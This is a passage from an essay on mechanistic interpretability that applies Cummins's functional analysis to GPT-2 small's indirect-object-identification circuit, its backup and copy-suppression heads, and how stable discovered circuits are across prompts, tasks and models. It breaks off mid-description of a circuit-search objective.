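The two accounts can assign different functions to the Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over much of the copying when researchers ablate the three Name Movers. Wang and colleagues guess that dropout is responsible for the backup behaviour, because it optimises a model to cope with parts that fail. If they are right, training favoured these heads partly because they fill in for others, so backing up is one of their selected functions.

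But training may have shaped the heads for other work, with the backup behaviour as a side effect. Backing up would then be like the sound of the heart. Several findings make this plausible:

- Most of the Name Mover, Negative Name Mover and Backup Name Mover Heads also influence the next token in repeated random sequences, so they have uses beyond IOI.
- *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the Name Movers promote a name, the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the Name Movers removes this effect, so the backups can respond without any special mechanism for detecting failure.
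- Self-repair also occurs in a model trained without dropout, as McGrath and colleagues found.
- Rushing and Nanda offer some preliminary evidence for the "iterative inference" hypothesis, on which successive layers keep refining the same prediction. It predicts self-repair as a side effect.

Wang and colleagues doubt that training would select for perfectly redundant parts. They think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only a narrow slice of the training data. Two heads that seem interchangeable on IOI might do different things on other text.

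None of this rules out dropout as a cause in GPT-2 small. A better test would be to train copies of the model with and without dropout, then check when the backup behaviour appears and whether it reduces the training error.

On Cummins's account, researchers don't need this history, but they must specify which ability they are explaining. In an ordinary run, the backup heads contribute modestly to the preference for "Mary". If the question is how the model keeps that preference after losing the Name Movers, the backup heads' function is to take over the copying. Gong and colleagues give evidence for this second role. Adding the heads their method selected to an incomplete IOI circuit lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. The label "Backup" describes what the heads do after damage, so it describes their role in an ordinary run poorly.

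Cummins also gives a reason to revise the minimal view. His left kidney removes waste from his blood, but it isn't necessary while the right one works. He adds that if necessity were required, scientists who knew only of the left kidney would have been wrong about its function, whichever function they named. The three Name Movers are similar, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by only 5%. The minimal view should therefore require that a part contribute to the behaviour. Researchers can test this by ablating the part together with its likely substitutes.

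### Why simple parts can explain more

Cummins argues that an analysis is more interesting as an explanation to the extent that:

- the parts' abilities are less sophisticated than the ability of the whole
- the parts' abilities differ in kind from the ability of the whole
- the way the parts are organised is complex and does much of the explanatory work

Cummins uses the noise made by the circulatory system as an example of an analysis that lacks these features. Each part makes its own sound, the sounds combine, and the heart's beating accounts for the throbbing. This is true, but it explains a noise by smaller noises, so describing the heart's function as making a throbbing sound adds little. By contrast, explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros is informative, because storing a one is nothing like solving a problem. Cummins accepts that no sharp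 line separates the two cases.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar argument about homunculi, imaginary little people inside the head. If I explain how you see by saying that a homunculus watches an inner screen, I still have to explain how the homunculus sees. But a team of homunculi can usefully explain an ability if each is less capable than the whole person. We can then divide each homunculus's job among still simpler homunculi, until the jobs are so simple that a machine could do them. Cummins later recast Dennett's and Fodor's explanations of intelligence in terms of a general theory of explanation.

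Suppose researchers had found one head in GPT-2 small and labelled it the "recipient finder". Its job would fully meet the demanding view's standard for richness of meaning, and ablating it might destroy the behaviour. But researchers would still have to explain how the head finds the recipient, just as they previously had to explain how the model does. Requiring every part to have a job at the level of the task therefore favours explanations that leave more of the mechanism unexplained.

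The IOI heads meet Cummins's conditions better. Detecting that two tokens match is much simpler than identifying the recipient, and different in kind. The organisation also matters, because no head could produce the answer by matching tokens alone. One group of heads detects the repeated token, another carries its location to the end of the sentence, and the Name Movers use that location to direct their attention. Wang and colleagues compare this location signal to a pointer, which in programming is a value that gives the address of some data instead of the data itself.

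The Name Movers copy a name to the output, which is the richest job in the circuit, but on their own they explain the least about how the model chooses between the names. Restoring their activations was enough in Asiaee's experiment because those activations already contained the right name. The simpler heads upstream explain why the Name Movers copied "Mary" and not "John".

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes a similar case from a 2021 OpenAI study of neurons that detect curves in an image model. Simple filters feed into neurons for rough lines, which feed into neurons for lines and early curves, and these feed into the curve detectors. None of these jobs involves identifying the dogs or cars that the network classifies, but together they explain how it recognises part of an object's shape.

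According to Rabiza, mechanistic explanations usually stop at parts that a field considers fundamental or unproblematic, and where they stop depends partly on what the researchers want to know. An explanation of IOI can reasonably stop at "this head attends to an earlier copy of the same token." Someone studying attention itself would go on to ask how the head's query and key weights detect the match.

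### The case for richer descriptions

"Interpretability in the Wild", which presents the IOI circuit, points out that one could find a complete and minimal circuit without understanding what its parts do. An early goal of the paper is to learn what semantic information moves from node to node.

This demand is fair, but the information doesn't have to concern giving or receiving. Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal part whose function is to encode information about something external and so drive appropriate behaviour. They call the internal state that does the encoding the vehicle, and what it encodes the content. In IOI, the vehicle is the vector that the S-Inhibition Heads write at the last token, and its content is roughly where the repeated name first appeared. The model uses this fact about the sentence, so the vector counts as a representation even though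 its content is simple.

The demand does require researchers to get the content right. Later work found that the position signal depends heavily on which side of "and" the name was on, so "position" was too vague a description, though the corrected one is no richer in meaning. Williams and colleagues list several things that might determine what a representation means, including its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other representations. Philosophers have not settled on one of these, so researchers should say which kind of evidence supports the content they propose.

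A different complaint is that the circuit uses a shortcut instead of working out who gave what to whom, as a person would. It selects a name that occurs only once. This usually works because people rarely give things to themselves, so the giver's name is unlikely to be the right completion.

If GPT-2 small really uses the shortcut, that is a flaw in the model, and a good explanation should report it. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does by adding a sentence that repeats the other name. For example, "Mary was tired" might come between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away.

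| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence naming the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence naming the receiver | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra sentence doesn't change who is giving, so it should not affect a model that relied only on the grammar. The model makes many more errors, which is evidence for the shortcut. Extra length can't be the cause, because an extra sentence about the giver slightly improves the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

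The model still ranks the right name higher in about 77% of the altered sentences. The three-step algorithm can't explain this, because it would have no name left to output. The S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, a pattern the original analysis did not cover. The model therefore does use the shortcut, but it probably does something else as well.

The experiments also could not have found everything the model does with grammar. The replacement activations preserved each template's grammar, so a component that responded only to grammar would seem to have no effect. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names within a particular sentence structure. Two of the 15 templates end with one person saying something to the other, rather than giving something. The complaint is therefore a good objection to presenting the circuit as an account of how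 GPT-2 understands giving, but not to the narrower claim that it explains the choice of name.

A simple label should distinguish a head from most others. Many heads might attend to the previous token or to repeated words at least some of the time, so a researcher could probably find a dull description for almost any head. Comparing heads shows that some simple labels do exclude most of the network. On repeated random sequences, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any of the model's other 142 heads. Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the top five for attending to the token after such a copy.

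Head 0.10 attends to earlier copies of names but not of random tokens, so its description needs to mention names. This label is richer in meaning but has weaker support, since it comes from inspecting the head's attention patterns by eye. Rich labels, like simple ones, can fit too easily. Luger and colleagues found that a head previously described as measuring line width also links the parts of split words. This risk is a good reason to demand baselines for every label, simple or rich.

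### A necessary part that nobody has explained

The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small is a harder case for the minimal view. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated it in their IOI study, the logit difference changed sign, so the model preferred the repeated name. The layer is clearly necessary under this ablation, but they assign it no role.

The minimal view requires a component to have an intelligible job as well as to be necessary, so it doesn't count this layer as part of the explanation. A view that required only necessity would have to count it. Until someone finds an intelligible job for the layer, the account is incomplete.

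A useful description would fill the gap by specifying what the layer adds to the vector for "John" and which heads depend on that addition. A phrase such as "prepares the tokens for later layers" is true but explains little, like Cummins's account of circulatory noise. Almost any early part prepares something for later ones, so the phrase can't be used to predict what would happen if the layer's output changed in a particular way.

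The layer might also support the model's processing in general, with no special role in IOI. Yao and colleagues left Pythia-1B's first MLP layer out of their circuit because ablating it disrupted the model too broadly. Cummins mentions a similar question about glial cells, which are part of the brain but may be only auxiliary to the nervous system. On his account, whether they belong to the nervous system depends on whether their abilities help to explain what it does. By that standard, researchers would have to show that the MLP layer contributes to the choice between the names beyond making the tokens usable.

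The heads' labels also depend on the first MLP layer. The copying test for the Name Movers started from vectors taken after that layer, so it shows what the heads do with those vectors but not how the layer produced them.

### Simple routes for a semantic distinction

IOI can be solved without regard to meaning, which may be why simple parts are enough to explain it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies a task that depends more on meaning. A sentence that begins "The bridge was designed by the" should continue with a person, while "The bridge was destroyed by the" is more likely to continue with a thing or event, such as a storm.

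The researchers measured the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people, minus the average for a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. A model passed a pair of sentences if this difference was positive for the first and negative for the second. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B each passed 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. They searched for circuits using only the pairs that each model passed, so their results don't explain why the models failed the rest.

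To measure faithfulness, they ran the model on the "destroyed" sentence and copied in the circuit's activations from the "designed" one. A score of 1 means the copied activations restored the full preference for people. Qwen needed 1.74% of its connections to reach 0.85, and the other models needed 7% to 13%. They then tested necessity by replacing the activations on the 20 highest-ranked connections with those from the other sentence. For comparison, they did the same with other sets of 20 highly ranked connections.

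| Model | Score after replacing the top 20 | Lowest score after replacing another 20 | Attention in the necessary heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.71 | Some early heads look back from "by" towards the verb, but several later ones attend mainly to the start of the text |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.03 | 0.74 | "By" attends to the verb, then the final "the" attends to "by" |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.70 | In one head "by" attends to the verb, while the other has no clear pattern |
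| Qwen 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.58 | Mostly each token attends to itself or its neighbours |

The top 20 connections are necessary as a group, but this doesn't show that every head they involve is necessary. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer is also among the most important. Since the two sentences differ only in the verb, replacing the activations there partly amounts to feeding the model the other verb, which may account for some of the damage.

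The necessary heads attend to nearly the same positions in both kinds of sentence, so their attention pattern does not depend on whether a person should come next. The vectors for the verbs already encode this distinction before the first layer. The first MLP layer contributes little directly to the final preference, and later MLPs contribute the most. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the heads mostly support routing by position.

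Llama's heads are a good example of how a simple job can explain part of a semantic task. The model has to choose a noun at the final "the", but the useful information is at the verb. Only attention heads can move that information, whatever it means, so the task requires some route between the two positions. These heads move it from the verb to "by" and then to "the", which is an intelligible job. If we excluded them because they don't compute animacy, we couldn't explain how the verb affects the answer.

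The evidence for this route is still limited to mainly attention patterns. These don't show what a head passes on, since a head that attends by position can still carry rich information in its values. To establish the head's job, researchers would have to change what it reads at the verb, then check that its output changes to match and that later components use the result. Even on the minimal view, Qwen's heads lack an explanation, because the researchers found no clear pathway from the verb to the final token. Like GPT-2's first MLP layer, these heads matter but remain unexplained.

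The richer label, "animacy circuit", also has problems. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the target words, using personal names and other named entities, the circuits often failed although the full models did well. The full GPT-2 model was 86% accurate and its circuit 5%, while the full Llama model was 94% accurate and its circuit 17%. The researchers therefore don't claim to have found a universal mechanism for animacy.

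Still, routing alone can't explain the behaviour. Something in the model, most likely the later MLPs, has to turn information about "designed" into higher scores for "engineer" and "architect". Punzo and colleagues have not identified what those layers represent or how they transform it, and they call their account of the parts' functions preliminary. The demanding view has a point here, because on Cummins's account the parts' abilities must together amount to the ability being explained. An explanation of a semantic behaviour therefore has to show how the model gets from the verb to a suitable kind of noun. That requirement applies to the explanation as a whole, so each part can still have a job as simple as moving a vector from one word to the next.

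## Checking that roles hold across prompts, tasks and models

Saying that a component copies a name, or moves a vector from one word to the next, explains a behaviour only if the component does that job wherever the explanation applies. Researchers can check this by changing the wording of the prompts, the task, the kind of text or the model, and broader claims need more of these checks.

| What changes | Claim that needs the check |
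|---|---|
| Wording | GPT-2 small uses this circuit for IOI in general, not just in the 15 original templates |
| Task | The Name Mover Heads belong to a general mechanism for picking one item from several |
| All text | Copying names is head 9.9's role, not just its role in IOI |
| Model or training run | Language models in general do IOI this way |

Someone who claims only that head 9.9 copies names in the original templates can skip all four checks. Passing one check is weak evidence that a role would pass the others. A head might copy names in every possible IOI sentence but do something else in computer code, and another model might do IOI without any such head.

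### Sentences that repeat both names

When Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary" in an extra sentence, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. They ran this test on the whole model but not on the isolated circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran it on both in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the receiver one extra time before the giving, for instance by adding "Mary was happy", and their TripleIO prompts mention her two extra times.

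The three-step algorithm has no answer to either kind of prompt. A version that removed only the most repeated name would answer "John" on TripleIO. These are the average results on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

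The model still favours the right name on DoubleIO, where a logit difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". Nainani and colleagues put the model's success rate there at about 89%, but converting the average logit difference into a probability gives the same figure. It isn't comparable with the 77% of sentences that the model got right in the earlier test.

More surprisingly, the circuit outperforms the full model, because of how researchers isolate it. In the full model, the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads respond at both the second "Mary" and the second "John", so the S-Inhibition Heads receive two competing signals. The original circuit includes those earlier heads only at the second "John", because the original sentences repeat no other name. Isolating the circuit therefore ablates the same heads at the second "Mary", which removes the difficulty that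 the new prompts were supposed to add. The remaining heads signal only that "John" is repeated, so the circuit steers away from "John" every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking".

The effect is clearest in S-Inhibition Head 8.6. In the full model, it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9 change in the same direction. S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

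To match the full model better, Nainani and colleagues restored the connections that run through the extra mentions of "Mary", 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. The circuit's logit difference then fell to 1.62 for DoubleIO and 0.97 for TripleIO, between 75% and 80% of the model's. The new circuits use the same 26 heads as the original and share 92% and 85% of their connections with it, partly because the researchers built them by adding to the old circuit. Path patching on the full model is better evidence. It identified the same Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads as before, and no new head had a large enough effect to be included.

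Nainani and colleagues also report that most heads attend to nearly the same positions as on ordinary IOI sentences, with shares of attention typically within 0.05 of the originals. That comparison comes from the isolated circuit, where S2 Hacking keeps conditions artificially close to normal. The heads kept their places in the mechanism, but their attention shifted more in the full model, especially in the Name Movers.

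How the model chooses between two repeated names is still unclear. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the receiver's name comes first. Head 2.2, a Previous Token Head, responds much more strongly to whichever name came first, so it may help determine which name the model chooses.

A small forum experiment from August 2026 put the repeated name inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control sentences used an unrelated name, such as "Cedar Park". Across 128 matched pairs, built from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names, the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one sentence.

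The Duplicate Token Heads detected the extra "Mary", placing more than half of their attention on the earlier one, compared with almost none in the control. But the S-Inhibition Heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two of them shifted noticeably towards "Mary". Detecting a repeat is therefore not enough to suppress the name. The experiment included no patching, so it can't establish what made the S-Inhibition Heads attend more to "John". The extra "Mary" was part of a place name and came before the second clause began, and the experiment can't separate these two possible reasons.

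### Algorithm, labels or scope

These results refute the three-step procedure as a general account of how GPT-2 small does IOI, since the model usually succeeds where the procedure gives no answer. The alternative rule, to predict whichever name isn't the subject of the last clause, also fails. Under that rule, extra mentions of "Mary" should make no difference, but they lowered the logit difference by 39% on DoubleIO and 65% on TripleIO.

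A graded description fits better. Repeating a name tends to lower the Name Movers' attention to it, by an amount that depends on where the repeat occurs, and the model favours the name that loses less attention. Nobody has yet tested this description by intervening on its steps. It predicts the same outputs as the other two descriptions on the original sentences, where only one name repeats.

The role labels hold up better than the algorithm does. In the "Mary Park" sentences, the Duplicate Token Heads still detected duplicate tokens, but later heads used the signal differently. The label "S-Inhibition" is too narrow because the heads can suppress either name, and Nainani and colleagues call them Inhibition Heads.

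The list of heads and positions holds only for sentences like the ones the researchers used to find it. A circuit that includes the Duplicate Token Heads at only one position omits what those heads do at other positions when the sentence changes. The researchers could fix this limit of scope by adding positions.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit matches its model worst. It found that the IOI circuit's output could be very different from GPT-2's even on sentences from the original task. Some of the worst cases had romantic settings, which suggests a specific, fixable omission, but others followed no obvious pattern.

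### The same output from different signals

A head can keep writing the same thing even when the signals that determine where it attends change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and groups prompts with similar circuits. For every head in a circuit, the method finds the parts of the residual stream that made the head attend where it did.

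In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the names, and the rest of the wording made little difference. Name Mover Head 9.9 belongs to both groups and copies the receiver's name, the correct answer, in both, but the signals it receives are very different. When the receiver comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature whose automated description is "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching feature at the end of the sentence, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two features match. When the receiver comes first, 9.9 can't use this match and relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

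This agrees with the earlier finding that the position signal depends on which side of "and" the repeated name was on. It also means that the explanation "copies the name it attends to" holds across the two orders, but "attends to the receiver because of signal X" does not. The descriptions of the signals are tentative because language models wrote and judged them. In a statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance.

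In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits instead formed many smaller groups that followed the surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". The result for GPT-2 small therefore doesn't show which changes of wording matter in other models.

Translation is a more drastic rewording. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits still grouped first by name order and then by language, because some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance was 0.88, but this is based on only six language pairs.

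### Reusing the circuit for another task

Evidence for a general role is stronger when it comes from a task that shares none of the original's content. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a question about coloured objects. The prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on this task. Even GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time, although its answer was always one of the three listed colours.

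Path patching found similar steps in both tasks:

| Step | IOI | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeat | Duplicate Token and Induction Heads find the repeated name | Mostly the same heads find the repeated object |
| Direct the copying | Inhibition heads signal which name to avoid | "Content gatherer" heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy the remaining name | Mostly the same heads copy a colour |

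Of the 32 heads in the IOI and colour-task circuits, 25 (78%) are in both. The other seven are three inhibition heads and a negative mover head used only for IOI, and three content gatherers used only for the colour task. The percentage depends on the cut-off, which was the most important 2% of heads at each stage. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues point out that the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

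The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore set the attention of these three heads and the negative mover by hand, dividing it equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

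The researchers supplied the right answer when they chose which colours to suppress, so 93.7% doesn't measure what the model can do. The change in the mover heads, which nobody had altered directly, is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. An inhibition signal therefore has the same effect on the movers in both tasks.

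This supports only part of the inhibition heads' role. Their output has a consistent effect, but different things trigger their attention in the two tasks. In IOI they respond to a repeated name, while in the colour task they attend to colours that the prompt has not repeated. Their role is therefore consistent across the tasks if it is defined as "suppresses whatever it attends to", but not if it is defined as "suppresses repeated words".

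### What a head does on all text

A role that holds in two tasks may still be a small part of what a head does. To call something the head's main role, researchers have to study ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* does this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, and describes its main job in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict that a word from the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they might predict "love" again.
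2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" more probable.

The researchers first looked at web text where the head most improved the model's predictions. In a sample from the top 5% of cases, 80% fitted all three steps. They then examined the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, if the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten whose logits fall most. If the head's query encodes a prediction of some token, the best-matching key belongs to that same token 96% of the time.

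Their main test removed everything from the head except the proposed job. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They scored the result as

effect explained = 1 − D(job only) / D(head removed)

where D is the average KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's. If removing the head entirely changed the predictions by 0.100 and leaving only the proposed job changed them by 0.023, the job would explain 77% of the effect. The real figure was 76.9%, measured over ordinary web text and not a set of templates.

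Copy suppression gives a reason for the head's odd behaviour in IOI. The Name Movers predict "Mary", the sentence already contains "Mary", and so head 10.7 suppresses it. When researchers ablate the Name Movers, the two negative heads have less to suppress, and their response accounts for 39% of the self-repair that follows. This is close to Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging, since copy suppression makes the model less overconfident. But the label "Negative Name Mover" was too narrow, because the head acts on far more than names. The label also left out the condition that the model must already be predicting the word.

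The account doesn't cover exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and 23% of the effect remains unexplained. Researchers have studied the other heads in the IOI circuit less in this way. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues noted in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that nobody had characterised the Name Mover Heads' behaviour across all text.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a component's role holds across inputs. In a discussion of causal scrubbing, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he worried more about explanations that hold only on narrow inputs than about incomplete ones that hold everywhere. When he studied how language models do arithmetic using only arithmetic expressions, he soon found partial explanations. They failed on ordinary text, where the components did other things that were often their main function.

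Buck Shlegeris replied that the standard account of induction heads has the same weakness. It describes what the heads do on repeated sequences, but they also do other things, and the account doesn't specify how much. Repeated sequences do cover far more text than IOI, though. Olah partly disagreed. He had looked informally at many random examples and thought most induction heads mainly do induction. He also distinguished a component that does several jobs from one that does a single job but has been described badly. For example, a neuron labelled as a golden retriever detector might turn out to respond to the floppy ears of several breeds, in which case the label was wrong but the neuron still does one thing.

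Head 10.7 looks like a case of the second kind, since one corrected description covers most of what it does. Olah's arithmetic components look like the first kind. We can't tell these cases apart by studying IOI sentences alone, so such a study can support a claim about what a head does in IOI, but not an unqualified claim that this is the head's role.

Olah compared the two kinds of explanation to two ways of describing proteins that compete to bind to the same target. A list of which proteins block which in practice is enough for familiar mixtures. A table of how strongly each protein binds also predicts what happens in a new one. "Copy suppression" is like the table. It implies that such a head should help with IOI rather than hurt when the model overpredicts the wrong name, and this is what happens in another family of models.

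### Other models and training runs

Tigges and colleagues searched for the circuits behind IOI and three other tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In these models, copy suppression heads improve performance on IOI. The models already strongly predict both names when these heads act, and the heads lower the prediction for the name that occurs more often, which is the giver's. Head 10.7 does the same job but has the opposite effect on the task. GPT-2 Medium's negative mover also helps, because it attends to the second mention of the giver. A label that describes what a head does could therefore apply across models where a label based on whether it helps or hurts would not.

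Tigges and colleagues found that, across model sizes, name-moving heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as the models learned IOI or just before. Later in training, some heads performed their function more weakly or stopped, and other heads took over, but the models kept solving the task in the same general way. A claim that some head copies the remaining name may therefore stay true through further training even if the claim that head 9.9 does so becomes false. However, the study identified each type of head with a measure designed for types that earlier studies had described, so a new kind of head would be easier to miss.

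Two circuits can therefore be the same in one respect and different in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which a finding might carry over from one model to another:

- function: some component in each model does the same job
- development: the component appears at a similar point in training
- position: it sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
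- relations: it interacts with other components in similar ways
- configuration: it corresponds to a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations

A head's index within its layer isn't on the list, because the numbering is arbitrary. Head 3 of layer 5 may do different things in two models, even if they have the same design and training data.

Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes. The runs differed only in their random seed. For each head h, Trott computed the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

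R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to its predecessor, and the sum starts at the second token. In nearly every run, strong previous-token heads emerged at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A curve based on the training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions varied more from run to run. Larger models developed these heads earlier and more sharply.

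Previous-token heads are a favourable case because attending to the previous token is simple and useful for almost any text. More specialised heads, such as Backup Name Movers, may not recur as reliably. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and the right attention pattern is necessary for the proposed function but doesn't establish it.

### Variation in the search itself

Before concluding that two models use different circuits, or that one model uses different circuits for two wordings, researchers need to know how much a discovered circuit varies when nothing relevant has changed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They used a popular automated method that scores each connection's effect on many prompts, averages the scores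 and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

Some of the variation across prompts comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. The fast approximations that most studies use increased the variation, often raising the standard deviation above the mean.

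They then repeated the search on altered data and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. These averages cover three models and up to three tasks, including IOI:

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
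| New dataset from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections each would have an index of 0.56 if they shared 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They also found that changing the search settings could produce almost entirely different circuits. In one model, two versions of the method found IOI circuits with an overlap of only 0.07. But those circuits were tiny, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so they are weak evidence about how the model does the task.

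Studies disagree about how much wording matters after allowing for this noise. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade text and found that rewording the instructions changed a circuit about as much as resampling the data did. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a scoring method that is less sensitive to resampling, then found a separate circuit for each prompt. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They found that circuits depended on the template in IOI too, and they doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every wording of a task.

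The difference may come partly from what the researchers compared. Two paraphrases of an instruction can be much more alike than two sentence templates. Averaging over many prompts also hides differences that appear when researchers identify a separate circuit for each prompt.

A large difference between circuits doesn't show that any component has changed its role. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. They found 75 circuits, and those for rare tokens looked different from those for common ones. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with other ranges. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

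To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same tests found differences in both structure and function. The negative result for token frequency is therefore informative, although it doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

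Testing each circuit on the other's inputs is thus a better check than counting shared connections. When Rai and colleagues did this with variants of the same task, the circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs. When a whole circuit fails to carry over, the test doesn't show which head's role has changed. To find out, researchers have to repeat the experiments that established the role on the new inputs.

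## Looking for rival circuits

Each test of an explanation compares it with the network, and passing means that the test found no mismatch. Another explanation nobody has proposed might also have passed. The two rules for IOI that agree on all the original sentences are a mild example. To support the claim that an explanation is the only one, researchers have to search for others.

### Small networks with many explanations

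Suppose a toy network has to output 1 when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. It has four hidden neurons and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is above 0.25.

| Neuron | Outputs 1 when | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | At least one bit is 1 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | Both bits are 1 | −0.5 |
| h₃ | Only a is 1 | 0.5 |
| h₄ | Only b is 1 | 0.5 |

With only h₁ and h₂, the sum is 0.5 when exactly one bit is 1, and 0 otherwise, so every answer is right. The same is true with only h₃ and h₄. The two circuits share no neurons and compute the answer in different steps, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either.

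Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that one cannot infer a unique explanation from the observed data. To study it, they trained MLPs on Boolean functions, which map bits to bits. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation as a sequence of logic gates and check each one against the field's usual criteria.

They tested two strategies. "Where then what" first finds a circuit and then interprets it, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. "What then where" starts with an algorithm and looks for a part of the network that matches it under interventions, as in causal abstraction. Neither strategy gave a unique answer at either step:

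| Strategy | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Where then what | Several circuits reproduce the network's behaviour without error | A single circuit has several valid interpretations |
| What then where | Several algorithms match the network under interventions | A single algorithm matches several different parts of the network |

The same circuit can have more than one interpretation. For example, a neuron that outputs the sum of two input bits is an OR gate if an output of 1 or 2 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

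The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. These results show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how many rival explanations a language model has. A function of a few bits has few possible inputs that could distinguish two explanations. A language model has far more, but it also has far more parts that could be combined into rival explanations.

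### Two subnetworks for IOI

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rivals in GPT-2 small itself. They searched for small sets of connections that can do a task when every other connection carries zero. The search gives each connection e an adjustable score lₑ, which determines how likely the search is to keep it, and changes the scores to minimise

fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ𝒸 × completeness + λₒ × overlap

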